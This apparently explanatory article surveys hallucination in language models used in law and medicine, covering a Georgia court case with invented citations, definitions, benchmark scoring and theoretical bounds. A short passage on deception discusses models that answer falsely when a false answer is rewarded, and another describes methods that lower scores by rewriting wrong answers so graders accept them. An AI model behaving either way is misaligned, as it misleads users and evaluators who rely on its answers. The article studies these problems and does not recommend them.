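# Hallucination in high-stakes uses of language models, and whether methods that improve reasoning reduce it

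## What counts as hallucination, and how reasoning might reduce it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and lawyers, doctors and civil servants use them to look things up and draft documents. Sometimes a model makes unsupported statements in the same assured prose as everything else it writes. Researchers call this hallucination. Several methods make models reason more accurately, and people often present them as a remedy for hallucination too.

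A murder case in Georgia shows how hallucination can affect professional work. In September 2025 a trial court in Clayton County refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years. The assistant district attorney had largely written the court's order, using AI software whose citations she had not checked. Nine of the cases cited in the order did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The errors came to light only on appeal, as Justice Land recounted in *Payne v. State* (2026). The prosecutor then identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs, including *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004), which appears not to exist. The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the order, suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, and told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared.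 WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reports that by October judges around Atlanta were requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings.

A use is high-stakes when someone acts on the answer, a mistake does serious harm, and checking is slow enough that people are tempted to skip it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum to federal agencies, sets out the US government's official test for the first two conditions. A use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that has a legal or other significant effect on, among other things, civil liberties or health. The memorandum still treats the output as the basis of the decision if officials approve it without looking at the underlying record themselves. The test does not bind a Georgia court, but a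 judge who signs an order full of unchecked citations is a fair example of what it describes.

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that any time AI saves a lawyer creates a matching duty to verify the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj bases this critique of practice on lawyers' professional duties and does not measure how long verification takes. If the argument is even roughly right, a method that made the answers more reliable would be very useful.

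### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Nobody chose what the individual numbers mean. Training set the rules for updating them by adjusting the model's parameters (billions of them in a large model) until it predicted its training text well.

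From the final hidden state the model computes a score z(w) for every token w in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v.

A decoding rule then picks one token. The rule may always take the most likely one, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

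*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses the example of a medical question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose that after "KRAS G12" the model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.3 (the numbers are invented). If it samples from these probabilities, it will name the wrong mutation, G12D, in about three runs in ten, and the rest of the sentence may look exactly the same.

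No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against the world. A legal citation has a regular form, with a surname, a volume number, a reporter, a page and a year, and a model can fill in that form with likely tokens whether or not the case exists. Errors can also grow through "snowballing", which *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) describes as one poorly chosen token compromising everything after it, because the later text has to fit with it.

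A reasoning trace is text that a model writes before its final answer. The model produces it with the same token-by-token loop, and each new token can draw on everything already written, so the trace works as a scratchpad for intermediate results. Like any other text the model writes, it can contain errors. In an example from Brunello, Nick has ten apples, sells four, eats half of what remains and then buys two. The model correctly calculates that three apples remain before the purchase, but then writes that Nick "now" has six, adds two and answers eight instead of five.

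Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, warn that a model's displayed reasoning trace is generated text and need not describe the hidden computation behind its answer. They use the term process faithfulness for whether the trace does describe that computation. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers alter the trace and observe the effect on the answer. Some companies also show users only a summary of the trace, or nothing.

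### Defining hallucination

Hallucination is generated content that lacks support under the task's stated standard, a definition that closely follows the wording of Yu and colleagues. The definition deliberately leaves the standard to the task, so it may be the facts of the world or a document the user has supplied. The word first referred to a mismatch with a supplied text. Researchers in machine translation used it for fluent output disconnected from the source sentence, then extended it to false statements in general once models began answering questions without a source document.

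A claim can be checked for factuality, which is whether it is true of the world, and for source faithfulness, which is whether the document the model received supports it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two checks disagree. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering may call it correct.

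Their remedy is to make every evaluator declare three things: the reference world against which claims are judged, the part of it available to the model, and a conflict policy, which is a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. This definition is narrower than the one above, because Liu and colleagues label some claims "unknown" and don't count these as hallucinations unless the evaluator stipulates that the document is complete. The wider definition seems better for professional work. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record does not want it to include an allergy that the record neither mentions nor rules out.

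The allergy illustrates an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not support. Brunello gives the example of a passage that puts the Eiffel Tower's height at 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, and a model that answers 1,083 metres, which is an intrinsic hallucination. If the model had added that the tower opened in 1889, the addition would be extrinsic, even though it is true.

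*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them. "Intrinsic" covers any inconsistency with the input, including content the input doesn't support, and "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data. Later work, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), uses the new definitions, so readers have to check which definitions a paper uses before comparing its numbers with those in other papers.

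The change has odd-looking results, which Bang and colleagues accept and defend. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 tells a user in December 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false, since Paris hosted the Games that summer, but under their definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. Conversely, if a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers, because outdated facts and invented ones need different fixes. But a lawyer who relies on a statute repealed after the training data ended has the same problem whether or not the error is called a hallucination. Outsiders also rarely know what a model's training data contained, and Bang and colleagues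 have to assume that it included Wikipedia.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to narrow the term differently, to confident errors only. They would count a reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe G12D" as expressed uncertainty because it warns the reader. Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. Outright abstention, where the model declines to answer or writes that it does not know, is easy to classify because it makes no claim about the question that could lack support. However, it lowers coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts.

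Errors also differ in how stable they are. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word confabulation for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The sotorasib answer that flips between C and D is an example. An error that a model makes every time because its training text contained a common misconception is not. Asking again can expose a confabulation but will only reproduce a consistent error. If the right answer appears in some runs, the model can evidently produce it, so a reasoning method that helps it make better use of what it has learned may be enough to correct the error.

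Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense from Farquhar, for an error that survives every rewording of the question and every change of decoding settings. If some variant brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. This section uses Farquhar's sense. Among questions that Kim's models could get right under some wording, the median share of 30 rewordings that worked was 17% for one model and 13% for the other, so a user who asked such a question twice would usually get two wrong answers. Kim's labels also depend on how many variants are tried, since another rewording can always turn up a correct answer that the earlier ones missed.

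Deception is a separate category, although it can produce the same false sentence. Yu and colleagues call an output deceptive only if there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. It is not enough that an answer is false, that the model repeats it when challenged, or that it contradicts the model's earlier text. An experiment that varies the incentives and the available information would help. If a model answers correctly when nothing depends on the answer, but falsely when a false answer is rewarded, missing knowledge becomes a poor explanation. Nothing in the Georgia record suggests deception, and a model completing a familiar pattern is enough to explain the invented citations there. Better reasoning might help with such errors, but there is no obvious reason why it should stop a model from concealing things.

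### A document that is out of date

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with a case that is hard to classify under these definitions. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the user asks who holds it today. For example, the passage might read "The director of the agency is Ana Ruiz", although Ben Cole took over last year.

| The model's answer | True of the world? | Supported by the passage? |
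|---|---|---|
| "Ana Ruiz." | No | Yes |
| "Ben Cole." | Yes | No |
| "Carla Diaz." | No | No |
| "The passage gives Ana Ruiz, but I can't tell from it whether she is still in the post." | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know." | Makes no claim about the office | Makes no claim about the office |

"Ana Ruiz" is a hallucination when judged against the world but a good answer when judged against the passage, and the reverse is true of "Ben Cole". The cautious fourth answer passes both checks but leaves the user without the name. Small changes to the task can change these judgments. If the user asks who the director is according to the passage, "Ana Ruiz" is both true and faithful. If the user adds a newer document that gives Cole as director, and the conflict policy is to follow the newer document, "Ben Cole" is both true and faithful.

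If the passage is dated 2021, then on a strict reading it supports only the claim that Ruiz was director in 2021, not that Ruiz is director today. The answer "Ana Ruiz" now goes beyond the source, and "Ben Cole" no longer contradicts it but is still an unsupported addition. A scorer that only matches names would miss both changes and still mark "Ana Ruiz" as faithful.

The example also shows a limit of reasoning. Reasoning might lead a model to abstain because of the date or the word "now" in the question, but it cannot derive Cole's name from the passage. The name has to come from the training data or another document, and if neither contains it, the model can do no better than abstain.

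### Four families of method, and three ways to a lower score

A reasoning-accuracy method is any method meant to make the answers a model works out correct more often. It can be applied during training or while the model answers. Thinking before answering means that the same model writes a reasoning trace first, and many products offer this as a setting called thinking mode. This is meant to help the model break the question into parts, recall related facts and catch its own mistakes before it answers. Training to reason changes the model's parameters by having it imitate worked solutions or by rewarding it when its final answer or its steps are right. Yu and colleagues caution that data, rewards and other choices tend to change together in such training, so comparing a model before and after measures their combined effect and can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

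The other two families intervene while the model is writing. Token-level methods score individual tokens or change which ones are chosen. One of them, context-aware decoding, compares the probabilities with and without the supplied passage and favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. Huang points out that if the passage contains a wrong date, this can make an answer more faithful to the passage but less true. It would likewise push the model towards "Ana Ruiz". Representation-level methods read or change the hidden states. Reading them is done with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something such as an error. Changing them is called steering, and usually means adding a fixed list of numbers during generation. A probe that predicts errors well shows where the hidden states contain information about them, but a further experiment is needed to test whether changing those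 states corrects any errors.

Developers of all four kinds of method report falling hallucination scores, but a score can fall in three ways. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 10. One method corrects ten of the wrong answers. Another makes the model decline ten questions it would have got wrong. A third leaves all 30 errors in place but rewrites the text so that the scorer, who may be a hurried person or another language model, marks ten of them as correct. Each method reduces the reported number of wrong answers from 30 to 20, and the first and third produce identical scores of 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined.

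Only the first of these is a correctness gain, meaning a rise in correct answers or supported claims that remains when the experimenter holds abstention, length and style fixed. The extra abstentions may still be useful. An admission in the brief that no authority had been found would have served the Georgia court far better than *Bryant v. State* did. But Bang and colleagues note that abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding knowledge, and in practice models seldom decline only the questions they would have got wrong. How well a model chooses which questions to decline depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Even when a model is well calibrated, someone must decide how much confidence is enough for a drug dose or a court filing.

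When a scorer favors a wrong answer, the reason is often fluency, meaning how smooth, detailed and assured the text sounds. A model can also lower its hallucination score by being vague. "Sotorasib targets a KRAS mutation" cannot be wrong about whether the mutation is G12C or G12D, but it is less useful to an oncologist who needs to know which. Huang notes that a method that removes claims or makes them vaguer until the rest meet a guaranteed error rate does not ensure that what remains is informative.

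## How hallucination is measured, and why rates disagree

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models working without web search. The rate is as low as around 1% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, but GPT-5 has a rate of 72% on HalluHard, the researchers' own set of conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Both figures can be right because the tests differ. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while Fan and colleagues looked for obscure material for HalluHard and count a claim as hallucinated whenever the source the model cites fails to support it. Test designers choose the questions, the definition of an error and the denominator, and each choice can change the rate substantially.

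### Short factual questions

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask a model for a name, date or number and compare its reply with an answer key. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) works this way, and researchers at Google later published a corrected set of 1,000 of its questions as SimpleQAVerified. Short answers are easy to score, but they are also easy to look up. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% on the original SimpleQA. An estimated 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so it has little room to measure further improvement in models that can search. Without search, such questions still test what a model has retained from its training.

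AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a harder test of the same kind. An automated system drafts questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law and health, and then filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. One question is which Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law in 2020. The models get no documents or search tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the correct answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

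Write c, p, i and a for the number of replies in those four classes, and N for their total. At least four rates are then in common use:

- accuracy = c / N
- wrong answers over all questions = i / N
- wrong answers over attempts = i / (c + p + i)
- AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The last of these divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, 100 × (c − i) / N, which runs from −100 to 100.

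Suppose model A gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Model B, which might be the same model after further training, gets 55 right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 9. Neither gives partial answers.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 55% | B |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 30% | 36% | A |
| Wrong answers over attempts | 43% | 40% | B |
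| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 80% | A |
| Net score | 10 | 19 | B |

B's developer could truthfully advertise that the model knows more and errs in a smaller share of its answers, while a critic could truthfully say that its hallucination rate had risen from 50% to 80%. The AA-Omniscience rate rises because it is a share of only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and that number shrinks as the model learns. If A turned 15 of its abstentions into correct answers and still made 30 errors, its rate would rise from 50% to 67%. The rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor estimate of how many errors a user will see.

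Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right one. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, A scores 40 − 30k and B scores 55 − 36k, so A scores higher when k exceeds 2.5. A lawyer who faces suspension over an invented case would probably put k well above that. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives another weighting. In the company's overall index of model ability, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination, measured as one minus the AA-Omniscience rate, counts for 5%. With those weights, A and B tie at 6.5 points each.

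A model can also do well by declining to answer. Complete abstention gives a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested, all of which attempted at least 42% of the questions. On the later scoreboard for the original question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. By the definition of the rate, MiniCPM5-1B must have abstained or answered partially on about 99% of the questions it did not get right. That is good behaviour for a model with little knowledge, but it does not make the model a good source of answers.

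The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which imply that about 12% of its replies were wrong and that its hallucination rate is about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, at 8%. Since the third-best net score on the board is 64, neither Gemini model can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gives more right answers than they do, but also more wrong ones, and these results don't establish which model a clinician should use.

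News reports often get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article about an earlier round of results, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. If the 88% is instead a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, about 40% of all its replies were wrong, which fits its reported net score of 13. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, likewise treats Carbon's figure as a share of all factual questions, which makes the model look worse than it is. Voss also compares the figure with error rates for summaries, which have a different denominator and a different standard of support.

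The same model's score can also change when the test or its grader changes. For version 1.1 of its test, Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer, added new ones and corrected others, and most models scored lower as a result. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also updated the models that grade this and other tests. Most models' scores on the overall index moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

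Published questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces memorized answers. Bang and colleagues avoid this by generating new questions for each run of HalluLens. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When version 1.1 of its benchmark launched in October 2026, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, so a model that later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on them.

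### Confidence and coverage

Counting abstentions shows whether a model answered, but not how confident it was, so some tests collect a confidence score with every answer. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

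To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the larger bin and zero in the smaller one, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging, then takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight and raises the error in this example to 15.5 points.

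The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%. A model that claimed 96% confidence in every answer would get about the same result. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the answer key, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. The same article reports that an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's organisers partially replicated that finding.

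A model's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to trust only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 46% of the time and always reports 46% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

A risk-coverage curve tests whether a model's confidence helps separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. An evaluator ranks the answers by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and traces out the curve. If confidence is informative, risk starts low and climbs as coverage grows; otherwise the curve is roughly flat. The area under the curve summarizes the result, and smaller is better.

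A scoreboard usually shows one point on each model's curve. In the example above, A has a coverage of 70% and a risk of 43%, while B has a coverage of 91% and a risk of 40%. A fairer comparison would hold coverage fixed by making B abstain on another 21 questions. A has 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If B's confidence were uninformative, the 21 would be a random draw from its answers, and B would keep about 42 right and 28 wrong. If its confidence were informative and, say, 15 of the 21 were errors, B would keep 49 right and 21 wrong. B's advantage at equal coverage is therefore about two correct answers in the first case and nine in the second, and the rest of its 15-point rise in accuracy came from attempting more questions. Published accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so a claim that a method produces a correctness gain needs either the whole curve or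 results at matched coverage.

### Asking the same question again

Evaluations normally measure accuracy from one answer per question, which does not show whether the model would get the question right again. Let q be a model's chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and suppose its tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is q^k. With q = 0.9 and four tries, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

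Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly when asked once. The first always fails the same 3%, so if every question is asked four times, it still answers 97% of them correctly every time. The second has a 3% chance of failing on each attempt at any question, so the share it answers correctly every time falls to 89% (0.97^4) after four attempts and 61% after sixteen. A careful user can expose the second model's errors, which are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, by asking again. The first model's errors are consistent, so someone who knew which questions it fails could avoid asking them.

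Google DeepMind built a benchmark on this idea and released it on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 elementary questions, some with pictures, in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. A model earns full credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across variants and repeated runs.

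The five best of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right, and they passed every family of problems when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed consistently, they passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the top model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between passing a family at least once and passing it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models evidently can solve these problems but sometimes fail to.

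The test measures general consistency better than it measures invented citations, because 73% of the wrong answers come from errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had failed it in four tries, and only if the failure looked absurd, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. The same arithmetic still applies to professional work. An office that runs one prompt on thousands of files depends on pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, while the accuracy figure in a product announcement is usually for single tries.

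### Long answers, one claim at a time

Lawyers and doctors usually want more than a single name or date. A paragraph of advice may contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so rating the whole paragraph as true or false loses most of the information. FActScore, published in 2023, introduced what became the standard approach. It split short biographies written by models into atomic facts, each a single checkable statement, and compared them with a reference, Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the reference supports.

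SAFE, released with LongFact in 2024, checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model extracts the claims, writes up to five Google queries for each, and decides whether the results support it. Fan and colleagues observe that the search service returns only snippets of each page. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if the snippet is ambiguous. Their successor to SAFE opens the cited pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it has enough evidence. Its judgments of whether a source supports a claim matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of the claims are hard even for people to judge. The comparison covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions and none from law or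 medicine.

Rates on the older tests vary greatly with the material. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models on FActScore and two LongFact question sets. Even a low rate per claim can leave a long document likely to contain an error. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors fall independently, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance. Someone who signs the whole document needs to know the chance that it contains any error, but most claim-level tests publish only the error rate per claim.

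Claim-level scores also favor shorter answers. A model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes thirty informative ones, so some designers also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Fan and colleagues instead sample five claims from each response, which stops long answers from dominating the total but gives no credit for completeness or precision.

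### Answers checked against a supplied document

A model's summary of a contract or a patient's record is checked against the document itself. Vectara, a company that sells AI search, has run a leaderboard since 2023 on which models summarise documents and a detector called HHEM estimates whether each summary contains anything the document does not support. Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported information or contradict the text they are given, even when that text is relevant. Vectara later replaced the leaderboard's documents because the leading models had similar scores, so rates from the old version cannot be compared with rates from the new one.

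Google's FACTS suite covers both kinds of standard. One part gives a model a long document and asks for an answer based only on it. Even a faithful answer fails if it doesn't address the request, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. Another part tests recall from training and treats Wikipedia as the truth. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers recommend looking at the suite's "hedging rate" as well as its accuracy, since a journalist may prefer a model that hedges to one that always answers. They also note that the top-ranked model is Google's own.

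How faithfully a model sticks to a document is a weak predictor of how accurately it recalls facts about the world. The University of Hong Kong scored models on both, with higher scores meaning fewer hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 got 100 for faithfulness and 49 for facts, while GPT-4.1 got 80 and 59. On these figures, a hospital would choose o3 to summarize its own records but GPT-4.1 to answer questions from the model's memory. The university's overall result averages the two scores, so it is a poor guide for either use.

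Some newer tests judge a finished piece of professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each deliverable against the task's source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A court would treat a brief in a similar way. Incomplete answers also fail, so a model cannot improve its score by leaving things out. Because the result is a pass rate, it does not show how many failures were due to hallucination. A companion test of 60 questions on long medical records passes an answer if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Under that rule, an extrinsic hallucination, such as an invented allergy, might pass.

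### Conversations with checked citations

HalluHard is the closest of these tests to how professionals use a chatbot. It has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

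In the three domains other than coding, Fan and colleagues then run two checks on each sampled claim. The reference check tests whether the cited source exists and its details are right, and the content check tests whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The order in the Georgia murder case contained both kinds of failure. Programmers rarely cite sources, so in coding the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead, and a single one makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

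The rates below are percentages from the February 2026 paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the rates are a better guide to how the test works than to how current products perform.

| Model | Legal | Medical | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
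| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The average combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate, so it should be read with care. The benchmark's website, Fan, Delsad and colleagues' *HalluHard* (2026), also puts the best configurations of both models at about 30%, which understates GPT-5.2's rate. The columns for law and medicine are more informative. Search cut Opus's medical rate by about two-thirds but left GPT-5.2's legal rate slightly higher, so it did not consistently reduce hallucination even within this one test.

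The test measures source faithfulness, though unusually the model picks the source. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the guideline it cites does not contain it, so a medical rate of 85.6% does not mean that 85.6% of the model's medical statements were false. The extraction step also keeps only claims that come with a reference, so a false sentence with no citation is not counted.

Search mostly reduces errors in the citations themselves. On research questions, it cut Opus's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, but 29.5% of claims still failed the content check. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still failed the content check. Content errors are harder for a reader to catch because the cited paper exists and has the right authors, and the problem shows only when someone reads it.

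Hallucination rates can also change during a conversation, which a test that stops after one answer would miss. Outside coding, rates rose in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

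A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that measured hallucination rates depend on the choice of questions. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that do not exist and others about real but little-known ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. They suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. A benchmark of fictitious legal cases would therefore understate how often a model hallucinates for a lawyer who asks mostly about real but minor cases.

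## What theory says about avoidable and unavoidable errors

A model might guess at an obscure legal case because it was poorly trained, or because any system that learns from text would have to guess. Most of the mathematical results on this question depend on a distinction between arbitrary and derivable facts. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no rule, so a model has to get it from some source. A derivable fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from other things the model has learned, even if nobody has ever written it down.

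### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will invent some arbitrary facts even if its training data contains no errors. One of their examples is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that wrote whole sentences this way would mostly describe meals that never happened.

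Their proof rests on idealised assumptions:

- The training set consists of n documents drawn independently from a source that never changes. Each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Nothing in the training data helps to separate true from false among the statements it leaves out, so each of these is equally likely to be true.

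Calibration here concerns the statements a model writes, not the confidence it reports. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z occur in the source with an average probability of z.

The proof also uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday for someone whose birthday is stated nowhere else in the set. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be new to the model.

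A calibrated model has to give at least about that much probability to unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the bound, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts seen once. If M is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million falsehoods for every fact and n is one million, the rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%. No much stronger bound holds in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate is no higher than M.

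The formula also allows a badly calibrated model to avoid hallucinating. For example, a model that only repeats statements from its training data never hallucinates in this setting. Kalai and Vempala therefore say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The result applies to base models, the raw text predictors that developers train further to make assistants. Kalai and Vempala expect this further training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

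Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that this way out is limited. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under assumptions like those above, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Without an extra assumption about probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken in this way. However, both papers count a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, so they would count a correct new deduction as a hallucination if it could not have come from the source.

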